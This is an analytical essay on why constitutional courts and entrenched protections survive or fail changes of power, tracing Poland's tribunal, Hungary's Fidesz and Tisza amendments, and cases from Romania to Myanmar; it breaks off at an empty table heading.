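In 1980 and 1981, reformers in Poland's communist party wanted a special court to try former leaders for the economic crisis. The experts who prepared the plans added a constitutional court, which interested the politicians much less. Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981, but three months later parliament wrote both courts into the constitution. The leadership assumed that the constitutional court would be a "nice decoration". If it caused trouble, parliament could override any ruling against a statute by a two-thirds vote, and the party controlled more than 90 percent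 of the members.

Party conservatives saw more clearly than the generals that a constitutional tribunal could threaten communist rule. A group of East German communists warned the Polish leadership in a letter that such a court would be a first step towards destroying communist government. The dispute delayed the tribunal's statute until 1985, when the party leadership accepted the fourteenth draft. The statute barred the tribunal from reviewing the martial law decrees of 1981. Garlicki thinks the delay helped the tribunal, because judges chosen in 1982 could not have acted independently.

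In May 1986 three of the tribunal's judges annulled a government regulation because only parliament could make rules about citizens' rights and duties. Officials demanded a rehearing, and the full tribunal confirmed the ruling 11 to 1. Over the next three years it decided about 25 cases, nearly all on government regulations and nearly all against the government. The outlawed opposition could not bring cases. By keeping to this narrow subject, the judges earned a good reputation without threatening the regime.

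That reputation helped the tribunal's judges in 1989. The new authorities dismissed every judge of the Supreme Court and reappointed only some, but they did not purge the tribunal. The terms of six of its twelve judges happened to end that November, so the new parliament could fill half the seats in the normal way.

Garlicki does not believe Solidarity's leaders thought of the tribunal as insurance. He says it was too early to predict who would be in opposition. They wanted Western institutions, such as the constitutional courts in West Germany and Spain, and Poland already had a constitutional court to build on.

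The first reason is a weak objection to the insurance theory, which starts from that same uncertainty. His other reasons are better. Nobody had to decide to create a court, and keeping one that had caused the new leaders no trouble is weak evidence about their fears. The politicians also kept the communist-era override. Between 1990 and 1997 parliament used it to reject eight rulings, about a tenth of those that found a statute unconstitutional. Politicians anxious for a reliable court would presumably have abolished the override sooner.

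The override did less damage than it might have, because no government after 1989 held two thirds of the Sejm, so each needed some opposition votes to use it. Poland still had a heavily amended constitution from 1952. The judges filled its gaps by deriving principles, such as a ban on retroactive laws, from a single clause that called Poland a democratic state ruled by law. They later derived rights to life, dignity and privacy from the same clause.

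### Insurance in the constitution of 1997

By the time parliament finished a constitution in 1997, power had changed hands at several elections. Garlicki accepts that the drafters could by then have had insurance in mind. They gave the tribunal 15 judges with single nine-year terms, so each new majority would have to work with judges chosen by an earlier one. They also let individuals bring complaints and phased out the override by October 1999. Garlicki still puts more weight on the wish to join the European Union and to protect rights.

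The drafters left one large gap by letting the Sejm continue to elect the judges by absolute majority, so a governing party did not need the opposition's consent. The tribunal stayed mixed for years because the elections of 1993, 1997, 2001 and 2005 each put a different side in power, and each fell in a year when seats became vacant. In 1997 the incoming centre-right could appoint six judges at once, but together with two who remained from an earlier centre-right period, they formed a majority of only eight to seven.

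This arrangement protected losers only while no side won too often. The drafters could have required a two-thirds vote for new judges, as Hungary did, at some risk of deadlock. They seem to have assumed that voters would keep any side from winning too often.

Part of the right had little say in the constitution because in 1993 several right-wing parties fell below the new thresholds for entering parliament. The former communists and their peasant allies won 303 of the 460 seats with 36 percent of the vote. Jarosław Kaczyński, who later led the party that took over the tribunal, was among the politicians outside parliament during the drafting. In the referendum of May 1997, 53 percent of voters approved the constitution on a turnout of 43 percent.

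### Two thirds in Hungary

Hungary's communists also overestimated their support, but they negotiated with less confidence than Poland's. Talks began in June 1989, nine days after the Polish vote, and opposition candidates won several by-elections that summer. Each side could imagine losing the first free election.

Hungary's negotiators agreed on a rewritten constitution that parliament could amend by a two-thirds vote. They required the same majority for laws on many ordinary subjects, including elections, the courts, the police and the media. This gave any group with a third of the votes in parliament a veto over laws governing much of the state.

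The uncertainty that the insurance theory requires was present in Hungary. The former communists had wanted single-member districts because they thought their candidates were better known. In the spring 1990 election, they won only one such district, and the party lists that other parties had pressed for gave them the rest of their 33 seats out of 386.

The leading party, the conservative Hungarian Democratic Forum, found that it would need the opposition's agreement for almost everything important. It had wanted the protection of the two-thirds rule before the election, but now it made a pact with its main rival, the liberal Free Democrats, to shorten the list of laws that required a two-thirds majority. In return, a Free Democrat, Árpád Göncz, became president.

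Hungary's Constitutional Court opened in January 1990 with exceptionally wide powers. Any person could ask it to annul a law, even one that had not affected them. A committee with one member from each parliamentary party nominated the judges, and parliament elected them by a two-thirds majority, so government and opposition had to agree. The court abolished the death penalty in its first year, and in 1995 it annulled parts of a severe austerity programme. The Polish drafters noticed, and Garlicki recalls that they feared their own tribunal might ruin the state budget.

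All these protections depended on no party winning two thirds of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament, because a majority of that size could amend the constitution without a referendum or an intervening election. The mixed electoral system also gave the leading party a large bonus in seats.

| Election | Leading party | Share of party-list votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Democratic Forum | 25% | 42% |
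| 1994 | Socialists | 33% | 54% |
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 71% |

In 1994 Hungary's Socialists, the successors to the communist party, formed a coalition with the Free Democrats that held more than 70 percent of the seats, enough to write a new constitution without other parties. Instead, they added a rule requiring four fifths of parliament to approve the procedure for drafting one, and when the attempt failed they left the old text in place. The Socialists did not expect to govern indefinitely, and they still had to overcome the reputation left by their recent past.

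Fidesz, the conservative party led by Viktor Orbán, won 263 of the 386 seats in 2010, five more than it needed for a two-thirds majority. It used that majority to remove the four-fifths rule, which the Socialists had not protected from repeal by a two-thirds vote.

### Bulgaria and Romania

Bulgaria and Romania started with narrower courts, and in both countries people from the old regime dominated the drafting. Ginsburg found this pattern in his regression on the region. Bulgaria's former communists held 211 of the 400 seats in the assembly that wrote the 1991 constitution. Only the president, the government, a fifth of the members of parliament and a few senior legal bodies could bring cases to Bulgaria's constitutional court.

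In Romania, the National Salvation Front, led by the former communist official Ion Iliescu, won about two thirds of the seats in May 1990. Until 2003, the constitution it wrote let parliament override the constitutional court's objections to a new law by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the court could do little to constrain a party with that majority.

Large opposition parties could still bring cases despite the narrow access to the court. In Bulgaria, deputies mostly from the former communist party asked the court to declare the main party of the Turkish minority unconstitutional, under a clause that banned ethnic parties. The request needed seven votes and failed in April 1992, when six judges agreed and five did not. In 1995, with the Socialists in government, their opponents used the same procedure, and the court annulled several laws, including changes to the rules on returning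 farmland to its former owners.

Romania's court protected a defeated side in 2012. A new majority suspended President Traian Băsescu and held a referendum on removing him. Nearly nine in ten voters supported removal, but turnout was only 46 percent. Băsescu stayed in office because the court upheld the requirement that half the electorate take part.

Hungary's far more accessible court had by then lost much of its power. The courts' design mattered less than whether one party could rewrite the constitution. In Bulgaria, and in Romania after its first years, no single party won enough seats to do that, so the parties opposing their weaker courts had less power.

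### Fidesz changes the rules

Fidesz almost immediately used its majority to replace the all-party committee that nominated constitutional court judges with one that reflected the parties' seats in parliament, so it could nominate and elect judges alone. In 2010 the court annulled a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance payments to public employees. Parliament then brought the tax back by constitutional amendment and removed most tax and budget laws from the court's jurisdiction.

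Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), by the legal scholar Tímea Drinóczi, traces how the judges responded. In 2011 they warned parliament against misusing its power to amend, but held that they could review only the procedure used to adopt an amendment. That April, Fidesz passed a new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, using only its own votes. It then adopted a set of "transitional provisions" and declared them part of that constitution, which would have put them beyond review. In 2012 the judges rejected that status and annulled many of the provisions.

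Fidesz replied in 2013 by copying the contested provisions into the Fundamental Law and adding a clause that limited the court to procedural review of amendments. By then the party had enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and chosen a majority of them. The court accepted the limit. Judges László Kiss and András Bragyova dissented, arguing that the court could still have reviewed the amendment under the text in force before the limit existed.

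In 2016, after the government failed to get enough votes for an amendment on Hungary's "constitutional identity", the judges developed the idea themselves as a defence against European Union law. Parliament later added it to the constitution.

Almost none of this required Fidesz to break the constitution's amendment rules. The party also used the two-thirds rule to protect itself against a later defeat. It gave judges twelve-year terms and the chief prosecutor a nine-year term, and it put subjects such as family policy and parts of the tax system under laws that a later government would need a two-thirds majority to change. A party that won an election with an ordinary majority might then be unable to control most of the state.

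These measures protected Fidesz if it lost power, but it did nothing comparable for other parties that might lose. It cut parliament to 199 seats, abolished the second round in single-member districts and counted winning candidates' surplus votes towards seats from the party lists. These changes helped it keep two thirds of the seats in 2014 with 45 percent of the vote. The extra seats for the winner made a Fidesz defeat less likely, but they would also give a winning opponent more power.

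### Law and Justice changes the judges

Kaczyński's party, Law and Justice, won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm in October 2015, with 38 percent of the vote. It was 72 seats short of two thirds, so it could not replace the constitution the way Fidesz had.

The outgoing government had made its successor's task easier. Civic Platform, the centrist party then in power, expected to lose. In June it passed a law that let the old Sejm fill every tribunal seat falling vacant that year, and two and a half weeks before the election the Sejm elected five judges. Three were to replace judges whose terms ended before the new Sejm met. The other two were to replace judges leaving in December, whose successors the next parliament was entitled to choose.

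The motive was plainly insurance, but acting on it weakened the protection. President Andrzej Duda, who came from Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five judges elected by the old Sejm. The new majority declared all five elections void and chose five judges of its own. On 3 December the tribunal ruled that three of the old Sejm's elections were valid and two were not. By then Duda had sworn in four of the new majority's candidates in the middle of the night.

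The new majority then passed a statute that let the tribunal annul a law only with 13 judges present and a two-thirds majority. The tribunal also had to hear cases in order of arrival, which would have delayed any challenge to the new government's laws. The tribunal annulled the statute in March 2016, but the government refused to publish the judgment in the official journal. When the tribunal president's term ended in December 2016, Duda replaced him with Julia Przyłębska, who was acceptable to Law and Justice. She admitted the disputed judges to the bench. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel including one of them was not a court established by law.

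Fidesz behaved as the insurance theory predicts for a party that can change the rules and expects to keep winning. Law and Justice is harder to explain. Its majority was narrow, Polish governments had usually lost office after a term or two, and it did lose in 2023. In Stephenson's repeated game, a party in that position would leave the court alone.

Several things may have outweighed that prospect. During Law and Justice's first period in government, from 2005 to 2007, the tribunal annulled much of the party's law on exposing former communist informers, so the party thought that accepting judicial review would greatly restrict what it could do in office. Many of its leaders had never regarded the 1997 constitution as theirs. Civic Platform's attempt to fill two extra seats on the tribunal also gave Law and Justice a reason, or at least an excuse, to think that its rivals would not show restraint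 either. Law and Justice could choose new judges with its legislative majority alone, and the remaining obstacles depended on the president and the government obeying rulings against their own side.

Law and Justice won again in 2019, which removed the protection that alternation in power had provided. By 2021 its majorities had elected every judge on the tribunal.

### Poland after 2023

Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk, the Civic Platform leader, formed a coalition with 248 seats in the Sejm. The coalition needed 276 votes to override a veto by Duda, who was still president, and 307 to amend the constitution. When parliament passed laws to reform the tribunal in 2024, Duda sent them to the tribunal for review. The coalition treated many of the tribunal's rulings as invalid and stopped publishing them, as Law and Justice had done in 2016.

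Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, won the presidency in 2025. The coalition had left vacancies on the tribunal unfilled to avoid lending the institution legitimacy, but in 2026 it began to elect judges. *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski 2026) describes how Nawrocki refused to receive their oaths, the largely ceremonial step that completes a judge's election.

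One of them, Maciej Berek, was a former minister in Tusk's government. The Sejm elected him on 4 September for a term due to begin on 19 September. Népszava's *Karol Nawrocki tovább blokkolja a lengyel alkotmánybíróság új tagjainak hivatalba lépését* (2026) reports that by early October the president had not set a date for the oath and was asking for documents about Berek's legal experience. An opposition would not choose a recent minister as a neutral judge, but the constitution gives the choice to the Sejm.

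The tribunal's leadership also resisted. Prosecutors charged tribunal officials with keeping the new judges out of the building, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges* (2026). On 30 October, amid protests and riots outside, a group of the new judges entered. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, claimed the right to act as head of the tribunal under a rule favouring the judge with the longest judicial experience. She suspended its president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and vice-president, Bartłomiej Sochański, for 30 days for obstructing its work.

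Korwin-Piotrowska said a disciplinary court would decide whether to suspend the two men as judges (Rzeczpospolita, *Anna Korwin-Piotrowska zapowiada kolejne kroki. Sąd oceni działania władz TK*, 2026). The prosecutor general had also asked the tribunal's judges to lift the two men's immunity. On 2 November Tusk was still urging Nawrocki to confirm the new judges (Euronews, *Polish PM urges president to confirm judges amid constitutional crisis*, 2026).

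Law and Justice's protections therefore held for nearly three years, and they may yet survive the events of October. They held mainly because the new government lacked the votes to remove them and the presidency stayed with the party's allies. The nine-year terms made a new majority accept judges chosen by an older one, as the drafters of the 1997 constitution had wanted, but the drafters had expected those judges to come from more than one side.

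Each side has now also used the other's methods. Duda refused oaths to judges whom the tribunal had found validly elected, and Nawrocki did the same to judges chosen by a later Sejm. Nobody negotiated a rule that lets a president veto any judge by declining to attend a swearing-in. If that rule holds, a party needs both the Sejm and the presidency to appoint a judge, but only the presidency to keep the court's membership as it is.

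### Hungary after April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a new party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament (n-tv, *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*, 2026). It needed 133 to amend the constitution. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, points out that Tisza won 54 percent of the vote, the same share as Fidesz in 2022, with almost the same effect. Fidesz now won 38 percent of the vote but only 26 percent of the seats.

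If seats had been exactly proportional to votes, Tisza would have had about 107, well short of two thirds, and Fidesz about 76, more than the 67 needed to block an amendment. Fidesz lost that veto because of the electoral system it had designed for itself.

Many of the officials Fidesz had appointed were still in office. Lawyers call them "veto players", people whose agreement a government needs before it can act. According to *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* (IACL-AIDC Blog), Magyar repeatedly invited the heads of the main constitutional offices to resign by the end of May. One constitutional judge called on the court's president, Péter Polt, to resign, and most of the others said nothing.

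Parliament then changed the constitution twice in a month. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past terms, so that Orbán could not return. President Tamás Sulyok had almost no way to stop it. According to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law* (2026), Fidesz had abolished challenges to an amendment's content, and a president could refer one to the court only on procedural grounds.

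The second amendment dismissed Sulyok. It passed on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, and Fidesz boycotted the vote. The government had threatened to begin removal proceedings if Sulyok refused to sign or went to the court, and he signed within the week. Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026) reports his objection that the presidency had become subservient to the government and was no longer a check on it.

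The same amendment brought back a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which ended Polt's tenure. Four of the court's 15 judges had to leave on 1 September (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek 2026, *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*). Fidesz had used retirement in a similar way in 2011, when it lowered the age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62 and forced out more than 200 of them.

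Other parts of the amendment restored limits on the government. The court regained its power over tax and budget laws, and its judges could again elect their own president. Parliament also shortened the list of subjects that need a two-thirds law, so the next ordinary majority, even a Fidesz one, can govern with fewer obstacles.

Another provision bars anyone who has served 12 years in parliament from standing again. It would exclude 22 of Fidesz's 52 MPs, according to bne IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era*, and hardly affects a party as new as Tisza. Hartwich (2026), in *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way*, argues that losers are entitled to contest the next election on the same terms as the last unless they agree to a change. Fazekas and her co-authors, who work for a human rights group long critical of Orbán, consider the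 12-year limit the most problematic part of the amendment.

The case for removing officials is stronger. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026) defends Sulyok's dismissal as an exceptional and temporary step towards restoring constitutional government. Fazekas and her co-authors agree that Sulyok's failings could justify removal but object that the government gave the public five days to comment and barely explained itself. In May, Sulyok had asked the Venice Commission whether such a removal met European standards. The Commission's delegation discussed the timing with the government in Budapest on 2 July, according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission President concludes visit to Hungary* (2026). Parliament voted eleven days later.

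Their proposal for the court would have gone further than the government's and been fairer. They wanted to end the terms of every judge elected without meaningful opposition involvement, then give the present opposition a real part in choosing replacements, with safeguards against deadlock. An age limit removes judges regardless of any flaw in their appointment, and it leaves the winner free to choose their successors. Šaravanja (2026), in *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke*, reports that parliament elected Tisza's candidate to the court on 27 July by a fast procedure.

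### The clause of 2013

Fidesz challenged both amendments in the Constitutional Court, whose judges its own majorities had elected. The court rejected the challenges in August, relying on the 2013 clause that let it review only the procedure for adopting an amendment. That clause, which Fidesz had written to stop the court from interfering with the party's own constitutional changes, now protected Tisza's amendments.

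Several judges in the majority disliked the result, but Verfassungsblog quotes none of them as wanting to reopen the question. András Patyi wrote that as a scholar he found some of the changes constitutionally doubtful, but that as a judge he had no power to review them. Polt, whose own job was at stake, dissented. In 2012 the court had judged Fidesz's transitional provisions by their content rather than their label, and he argued that it should use the same reasoning to decide first whether Tisza's changes were genuine constitutional rules.

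Drinóczi criticises the judges for treating Orbán's constitutional changes and the attempt to undo them as much the same. The two governments' purposes may well differ, but a court reviewing amendments by their purpose would need a standard for judging it, and the Fundamental Law does not supply one. The ruling also leaves future losers exposed. If Fidesz or another party wins a two-thirds majority, the same precedent will allow it to dismiss Tisza's president and judges.

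The protections that Fidesz had entrenched therefore failed within three months of Tisza taking office in May. Long terms of office and two-thirds laws would probably have obstructed an opponent with 110 seats for years, as their equivalents did in Poland, but they could not obstruct Tisza, which had 141. Fidesz had prepared for a narrow defeat, perhaps because it could not imagine losing heavily after four victories in a row.

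Tisza may be taking its own possible defeat more seriously. In July it said it wanted to make a constitutional majority harder to win (Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026)). One explanation, from the insurance theory, is that the current system would give Tisza's successor the same advantage. Magyar had also promised voters a constitution that would not exclude the other side, and Hungary wanted the European Union to release money it had frozen over the rule of law. Tisza would give up more by changing the system while it still leads than by changing it just before a likely defeat, so the timing will help indicate how much advantage it is willing to give up.

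On 4 December the government published a bill on how to draft the new constitution. A 40-member body would help prepare it. The governing party would name 10 members and the parliamentary opposition 6 (Molnár 2026, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*). Parties outside parliament would name 4, civil organisations concerned with the rule of law 7, law faculties and research institutions 10, and the bar, the judges' council and the chief prosecutor one each. Magyar expects the work to take about a year and a referendum to follow. He also said that parliament would change the electoral law during the process and that the next election would take place under the new rules.

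The political scientist Gábor Török sees self-restraint in the proposal because Tisza would name only a quarter of the body's members. He also notes, as Gábor (2026) reports in *Így készül az új alkotmány*, that the body would have no decision-making power. The government would write the final text, and Tisza has enough seats to adopt it without opposition votes.

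## Which protections outlast a shift in power?

Tisza removed most of Fidesz's protections within three months of taking office in Hungary, while Poland's coalition struggled for nearly three years against a tribunal that Law and Justice had filled. Tisza had the votes to rewrite the constitution, which the Polish coalition lacked. This difference fits the view that written limits hold by themselves because they are hard to change. On a competing view, a majority respects a limit only while someone can punish it for a breach, however hard the limit is to amend.

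Neither view fits every case. From 2004 to 2009 the ANC had enough votes to amend South Africa's bill of rights but did not amend it. Law and Justice was 72 seats short of what it needed to amend Poland's constitution, but it still took control of the Constitutional Tribunal.

### How a limit takes root

After losing the American elections of 1800, the Federalist party created new judgeships and filled them with its supporters before Thomas Jefferson took office. Jefferson's party repealed the law that created the posts, began impeaching Federalist judges, and frightened the Supreme Court into caution. Levinson cites the episode against theories such as Hirschl's, which do not explain why a new majority would tolerate judges who represent the old elite.

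Some limits nevertheless become hard to attack, and Levinson collects several reasons. People who disagree about policy may all prefer a settled way of resolving disputes to a fight over the method itself. Once the method exists, parties organise themselves around the electoral system, and campaign groups hire lawyers and learn how to win in court, so both would lose something if the rules changed. Rules can also create their own supporters, since people who have just gained the vote will not vote to give it up. After a few decades, many people can hardly imagine doing things another way.

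These reasons do not explain why a court should be safer than an ordinary policy, since a tax break also creates people who will defend it. Levinson argues that a court is safer because nobody can be sure whom it will help next. A group that loses one case may win another, and it cannot be confident that a different court would treat it better. He compares this to a university department split into two camps, where both may accept the decisions of an appointments committee because each expects to get some of its candidates and a fight over every post would hurt everyone. By the same reasoning, a clause that guarantees seats to a named group should be easier to remove than a court, because everyone else knows that the clause will never help them.

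Weingast puts more weight on fear. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* summarises three conditions he and Sonia Mittal think a stable constitution must meet. It must limit what any government can do, so that losing an election is not a disaster worth fighting to prevent. The limits must be clear enough that people who disagree about much else can recognise a breach. The constitution must also adapt when circumstances change.

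Clarity matters because resistance usually works only if enough people join in. Suppose each of two groups loses 10 if a breach succeeds, a group loses 3 by resisting, and resistance works only if both take part. A group that resists alone loses 13, so it should resist only if it thinks the chance that the other will join is above 30 percent. If resisting means losing 6, the chance has to be above 60 percent. An obvious breach of a well-known rule makes each group more confident that the other will act. Fidesz rarely gave its opponents an obvious breach to resist, because it made nearly all its changes by valid amendment.

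A government that lacks the votes required by a demanding amendment rule can get its way only by breaking the rule openly, which gives its opponents a violation to rally against. Demanding procedures therefore restrain governments partly through the threat of punishment, which itself depends partly on the procedures to make violations obvious.

### Democracies since 1975

The best statistical evidence on which protections are associated with stable democracy comes from Graham and colleagues. They study every democracy from 1975 to 2015, a period in which 37 broke down. They combine 19 institutions into indices of inclusive, dispersive and constraining power-sharing, the last of which includes independent courts, civilian control of the army and religious freedom. They then test whether a country's institutions in one year predict whether it is still a democracy five years later.

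Democracies had, on average, a 95.1 percent chance of surviving five years. With one standard deviation more constraining power-sharing, the chance was 97.5 percent, so the risk of breakdown was about half as large. If those rates stayed constant for twenty years, 82 percent of average democracies would survive, compared with 90 percent of the more constrained ones. Inclusive and dispersive power-sharing made no detectable difference in the full sample.

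In the ten years after a civil war, moving from a low level of constraining power-sharing (the 10th percentile) to a high one (the 90th) raised democracy's estimated chance of survival by 20.9 percent. The same increase in inclusive power-sharing raised it by 8.3 percent, while in dispersive power-sharing it lowered the chance by 19.7 percent. Under dispersive arrangements, regional governments can give leaders money, armed followers and a reason to appeal only to their own ethnic group. However, these estimates are based on just 31 periods of democracy, and only two of those with above-average inclusion broke down, in Lebanon and Pakistan.

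Graham and colleagues also separated breakdowns by cause. Constraining institutions protected democracies against military coups and violent protest. Their effect on takeovers by elected leaders was in the expected direction but too weak to distinguish from chance. Inclusive power-sharing did protect against such takeovers. The insurance theory is mainly about what the winner of an election might do to the loser, and the evidence for courts and similar limits is weakest for this threat. Because the index combines several institutions, it also cannot show how much of the overall benefit comes from courts.

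The main results control for income, growth, population, dependence on fuel exports, ethnic division, democracy in neighbouring countries, earlier breakdowns and the age of the regime. Adding civil liberties, recent changes of leader and the strength of the legislature did not change the finding on constraints. Using data on institutions from five years earlier reduces the risk of counting reforms that a government rushed through during a crisis, but an elected leader who takes over slowly may weaken the judges more than five years before democracy ends. Weak constraints would then be an early stage of the breakdown.

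Countries do not adopt these institutions at random. Politicians who already trust each other may find it easier both to accept an independent court and to sustain a democracy. Graham and colleagues try to address this with instrumental variables. They use legal tradition, colonial history and past state strength for constraining power-sharing, colonial history and geography, such as mountains and population density, for dispersive power-sharing, and the practices of the former colonial power for inclusive power-sharing. The results held up, but colonial rule also affected schools, trade and ethnic relations, and a state that worked well a century ago may be better at running elections now. If so, the instruments affect democracy in ways other than through power-sharing, and part of the selection problem remains.

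A particular protection can also fail while democracy survives, so an opposition can lose the protection of a court years before a study of this kind records any breakdown. Graham and colleagues mention Hungary and Poland as countries where democracy had eroded, separately from the 37 where it broke down.

### Constitutions that bend

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 constitutions since 1789 and estimated that half are gone by the age of 18. Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives 19 years. The risk of replacement peaked at about 10 years and again at about 35, and only began to settle near 50. If people simply grew used to constitutions, the risk should fall steadily with age.

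Constitutions that were hard to amend did not last as long. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Elkins and colleagues reason that rulers who cannot amend a limit may throw out the whole constitution. Getúlio Vargas did this in Brazil in 1937, when the 1934 constitution barred him from running again. Constitutions also lasted longer if they provided for judicial review, perhaps because judges could reinterpret them as circumstances changed.

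This is a weaker argument against entrenchment than it looks, because it concerns the survival of the document and not of the protections inside it. Presidents in Argentina, Brazil and Colombia persuaded their legislatures to amend the limits on their own re-election. Elkins and colleagues count those constitutions as survivors, although any opponent who had relied on the limits lost that protection. Pinochet's constitution of 1980 is still in force in Chile, but most of the devices that protected his side are gone.

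Mexico's one-term limit for presidents lasted even under a dominant party. Congress loosened it in the 1920s so that Álvaro Obregón could return to office, then restored it after his assassination, and no president has broken it since. Elkins and colleagues credit the prestige of the 1917 constitution. Ambitious men in the ruling party also had an interest in keeping the rule, because each president's departure gave one of them a chance at the job.

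The US Constitution is a poor guide for other countries. It has lasted more than two centuries despite being very hard to amend, and *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of the 2009 book, compares it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who was still smoking at 117 and lived to 122.

### Courts that cannot defend themselves

A court can rule that an attack on it is illegal, but the ruling only works if the attackers obey it. Versteeg (2026) concludes in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* that judges can do little to save themselves once a determined majority moves against them. Some attacks are legal. In 2016, Arizona enlarged its supreme court from five judges to seven, and Georgia enlarged its own from seven to nine. Neither state's constitution fixed an exact number of judges.

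Israel's Supreme Court held out longer than Poland's tribunal. In January 2023 Benjamin Netanyahu's government announced a plan to curb the court's powers and change how politicians and judges chose its members. Protests lasted more than 29 weeks, and strikes disrupted flights and medical services. In July the Knesset passed one part of the plan, an amendment that stopped judges from reviewing whether ministers' decisions were reasonable. The court struck the amendment down by 8 votes to 7 in January 2024, and the government complied. The government then concentrated on appointments, delaying the choice of a new court president for 15 months and passing a law in 2025 that gave politicians more say over who becomes a judge.

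Poles protested too, but voters did not punish Law and Justice for the breach at the next election because too many of them liked the government for other reasons. Versteeg notes that the party's support rose to as much as 47 percent in some polls after it took over the tribunal, helped by a strong economy and generous welfare spending.

Versteeg suggests that judges should build support before they need it, above all by not always ruling for the same side. In its early years, for example, South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down both apartheid-era laws and new ANC laws. The advice is sensible, but judges have only limited control over how politicians see them. Poland's Law and Justice party regarded the country's constitutional tribunal as an arm of the opposition largely because of who had appointed its members.

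In Bolivia, the constitutional court removed a protection that the opposition had negotiated. Evo Morales's party had a majority in the assembly that began writing a new constitution in 2006, but it needed two thirds. To get the opposition's votes, it accepted a limit of one re-election, counting the term Morales was already serving. *How the Bolivian Constitutional Court Helped the Morales Regime* (Verdugo, 2017) describes how the court weakened and then removed this limit. In 2013 it approved a law that did not count Morales's first term. In 2016 voters narrowly rejected an amendment that would have let him run again. The following year the court set the limit aside, ruling that it violated the right to stand for office in the American Convention on Human Rights.

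The opposition had very little say over who sat on that court. Candidates needed the approval of two thirds of the legislature before the public voted on them, and from 2010 Morales's party held two thirds by itself. Verdugo concludes that once negotiators have agreed on insurance, the challenge is to make sure it takes effect and survives.

Morales eventually lost office over the issue. After a disputed election in October 2019, protests spread, the head of the army urged him to resign, and he left the country. His supporters call this a coup, while his opponents say he had no right to be on the ballot. Either way, the term limit would have settled the question peacefully if the court had enforced it.

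### Chile, Zimbabwe and Myanmar

Outgoing rulers in these three countries obtained guaranteed seats in parliament for people they expected to support them. Levinson's reasoning implies that such guarantees should be fragile.

Chile's constitution provided for nine appointed senators, four of them former military and police commanders. In December 1989 the centre-left won 22 of the 38 elected seats, but the nine senators chosen under Pinochet gave the right a majority of 25 to 22, which let it block constitutional reform for years. The advantage slowly shrank as the appointees' eight-year terms ended and elected presidents gained a share of the new appointments. By 2005 the right could expect the next group of appointees to favour its opponents, and Congress abolished the posts almost unanimously.

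Chile's right gave up a protection that had stopped working, but it defended its other main protection, the electoral system, which still worked, and kept it for ten more years. Each district elected two members, and the leading list won both seats only if it got twice as many votes as the runner-up. A coalition with little more than a third of the vote could therefore win half the seats.

Zimbabwe's independence settlement of 1979 reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for white voters, a few percent of the population. For the first seven years, only a unanimous vote of the house could change this. After that, 70 votes were enough, so the 80 other members could abolish the seats without any white members' votes. Parliament abolished them in 1987, within months of the seven years ending.

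White farmers were better protected by their economic importance. The constitution's property clause was specially entrenched for ten years, and the government weakened it in 1990, but large-scale seizures of farms began only in 2000. By then Robert Mugabe's government had lost a referendum and faced its first serious electoral challenge, from a party that many white farmers supported. When the Supreme Court ruled against the seizures, the government forced out the chief justice. Fear of losing an election led the government to attack its opponents' protections, whereas the simple insurance theory predicts that it would seek protections for itself. Levinson also cites research arguing that Mugabe used hostile rhetoric and harsh policies to make white farmers emigrate, which left fewer people to defend the old arrangements.

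Myanmar's generals wrote themselves a much stronger guarantee. Under the 2008 constitution, the commander-in-chief appoints a quarter of the members of parliament, and the army controls the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Amendments need more than three quarters of the votes, so no civilian majority could legally remove these powers without the army's votes. In 2020 the National League for Democracy, led by Aung San Suu Kyi, tried to reduce the army's quota of seats, but the army's members blocked the change.

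The quota did not guarantee the army the presidency. With 166 of the 664 seats in the combined parliament, it needed 167 more votes to choose a president, and its allied party won only 33 seats in the election of November 2020. The commander, Min Aung Hlaing, was due to retire within months. On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was to meet, the army arrested Suu Kyi and took power.

Insurance is supposed to make defeat tolerable, so the coup was a serious failure, even though the legal protection had worked exactly as its drafters intended. The generals could still gain by breaking the settlement, and civilians had no quick way to punish them for it. Alberts and colleagues warn about this situation, in which only one side can punish the other. The constitution had few other defenders. While the army was still drafting it, Elkins and colleagues cited the drafting as an extreme example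 of an illegitimate process, because the generals had excluded the party that won 80 percent of the seats at the previous election.

### Protections with an end date

Zimbabwe's reserved seats were guaranteed for a minimum period, while Myanmar's quota had no end date. A sunset clause makes a protection less valuable to the people it covers, but it gives the other side a reason to wait for the protection to expire.

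Suppose the majority loses 10 a year by honoring a protection, would suffer a single penalty of 45 for breaking it, and gives each year's loss 90 percent of the weight of the year before. A permanent protection then means a total loss of 100, so the majority does better by breaking the agreement. If the protection lasts five years, the loss is 41, and the majority does better by waiting for it to expire. With two years left, the remaining loss is only 19, so the majority would keep its word even if the protected side had lost more than half its power to punish a breach.

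| Protection | Agreed length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
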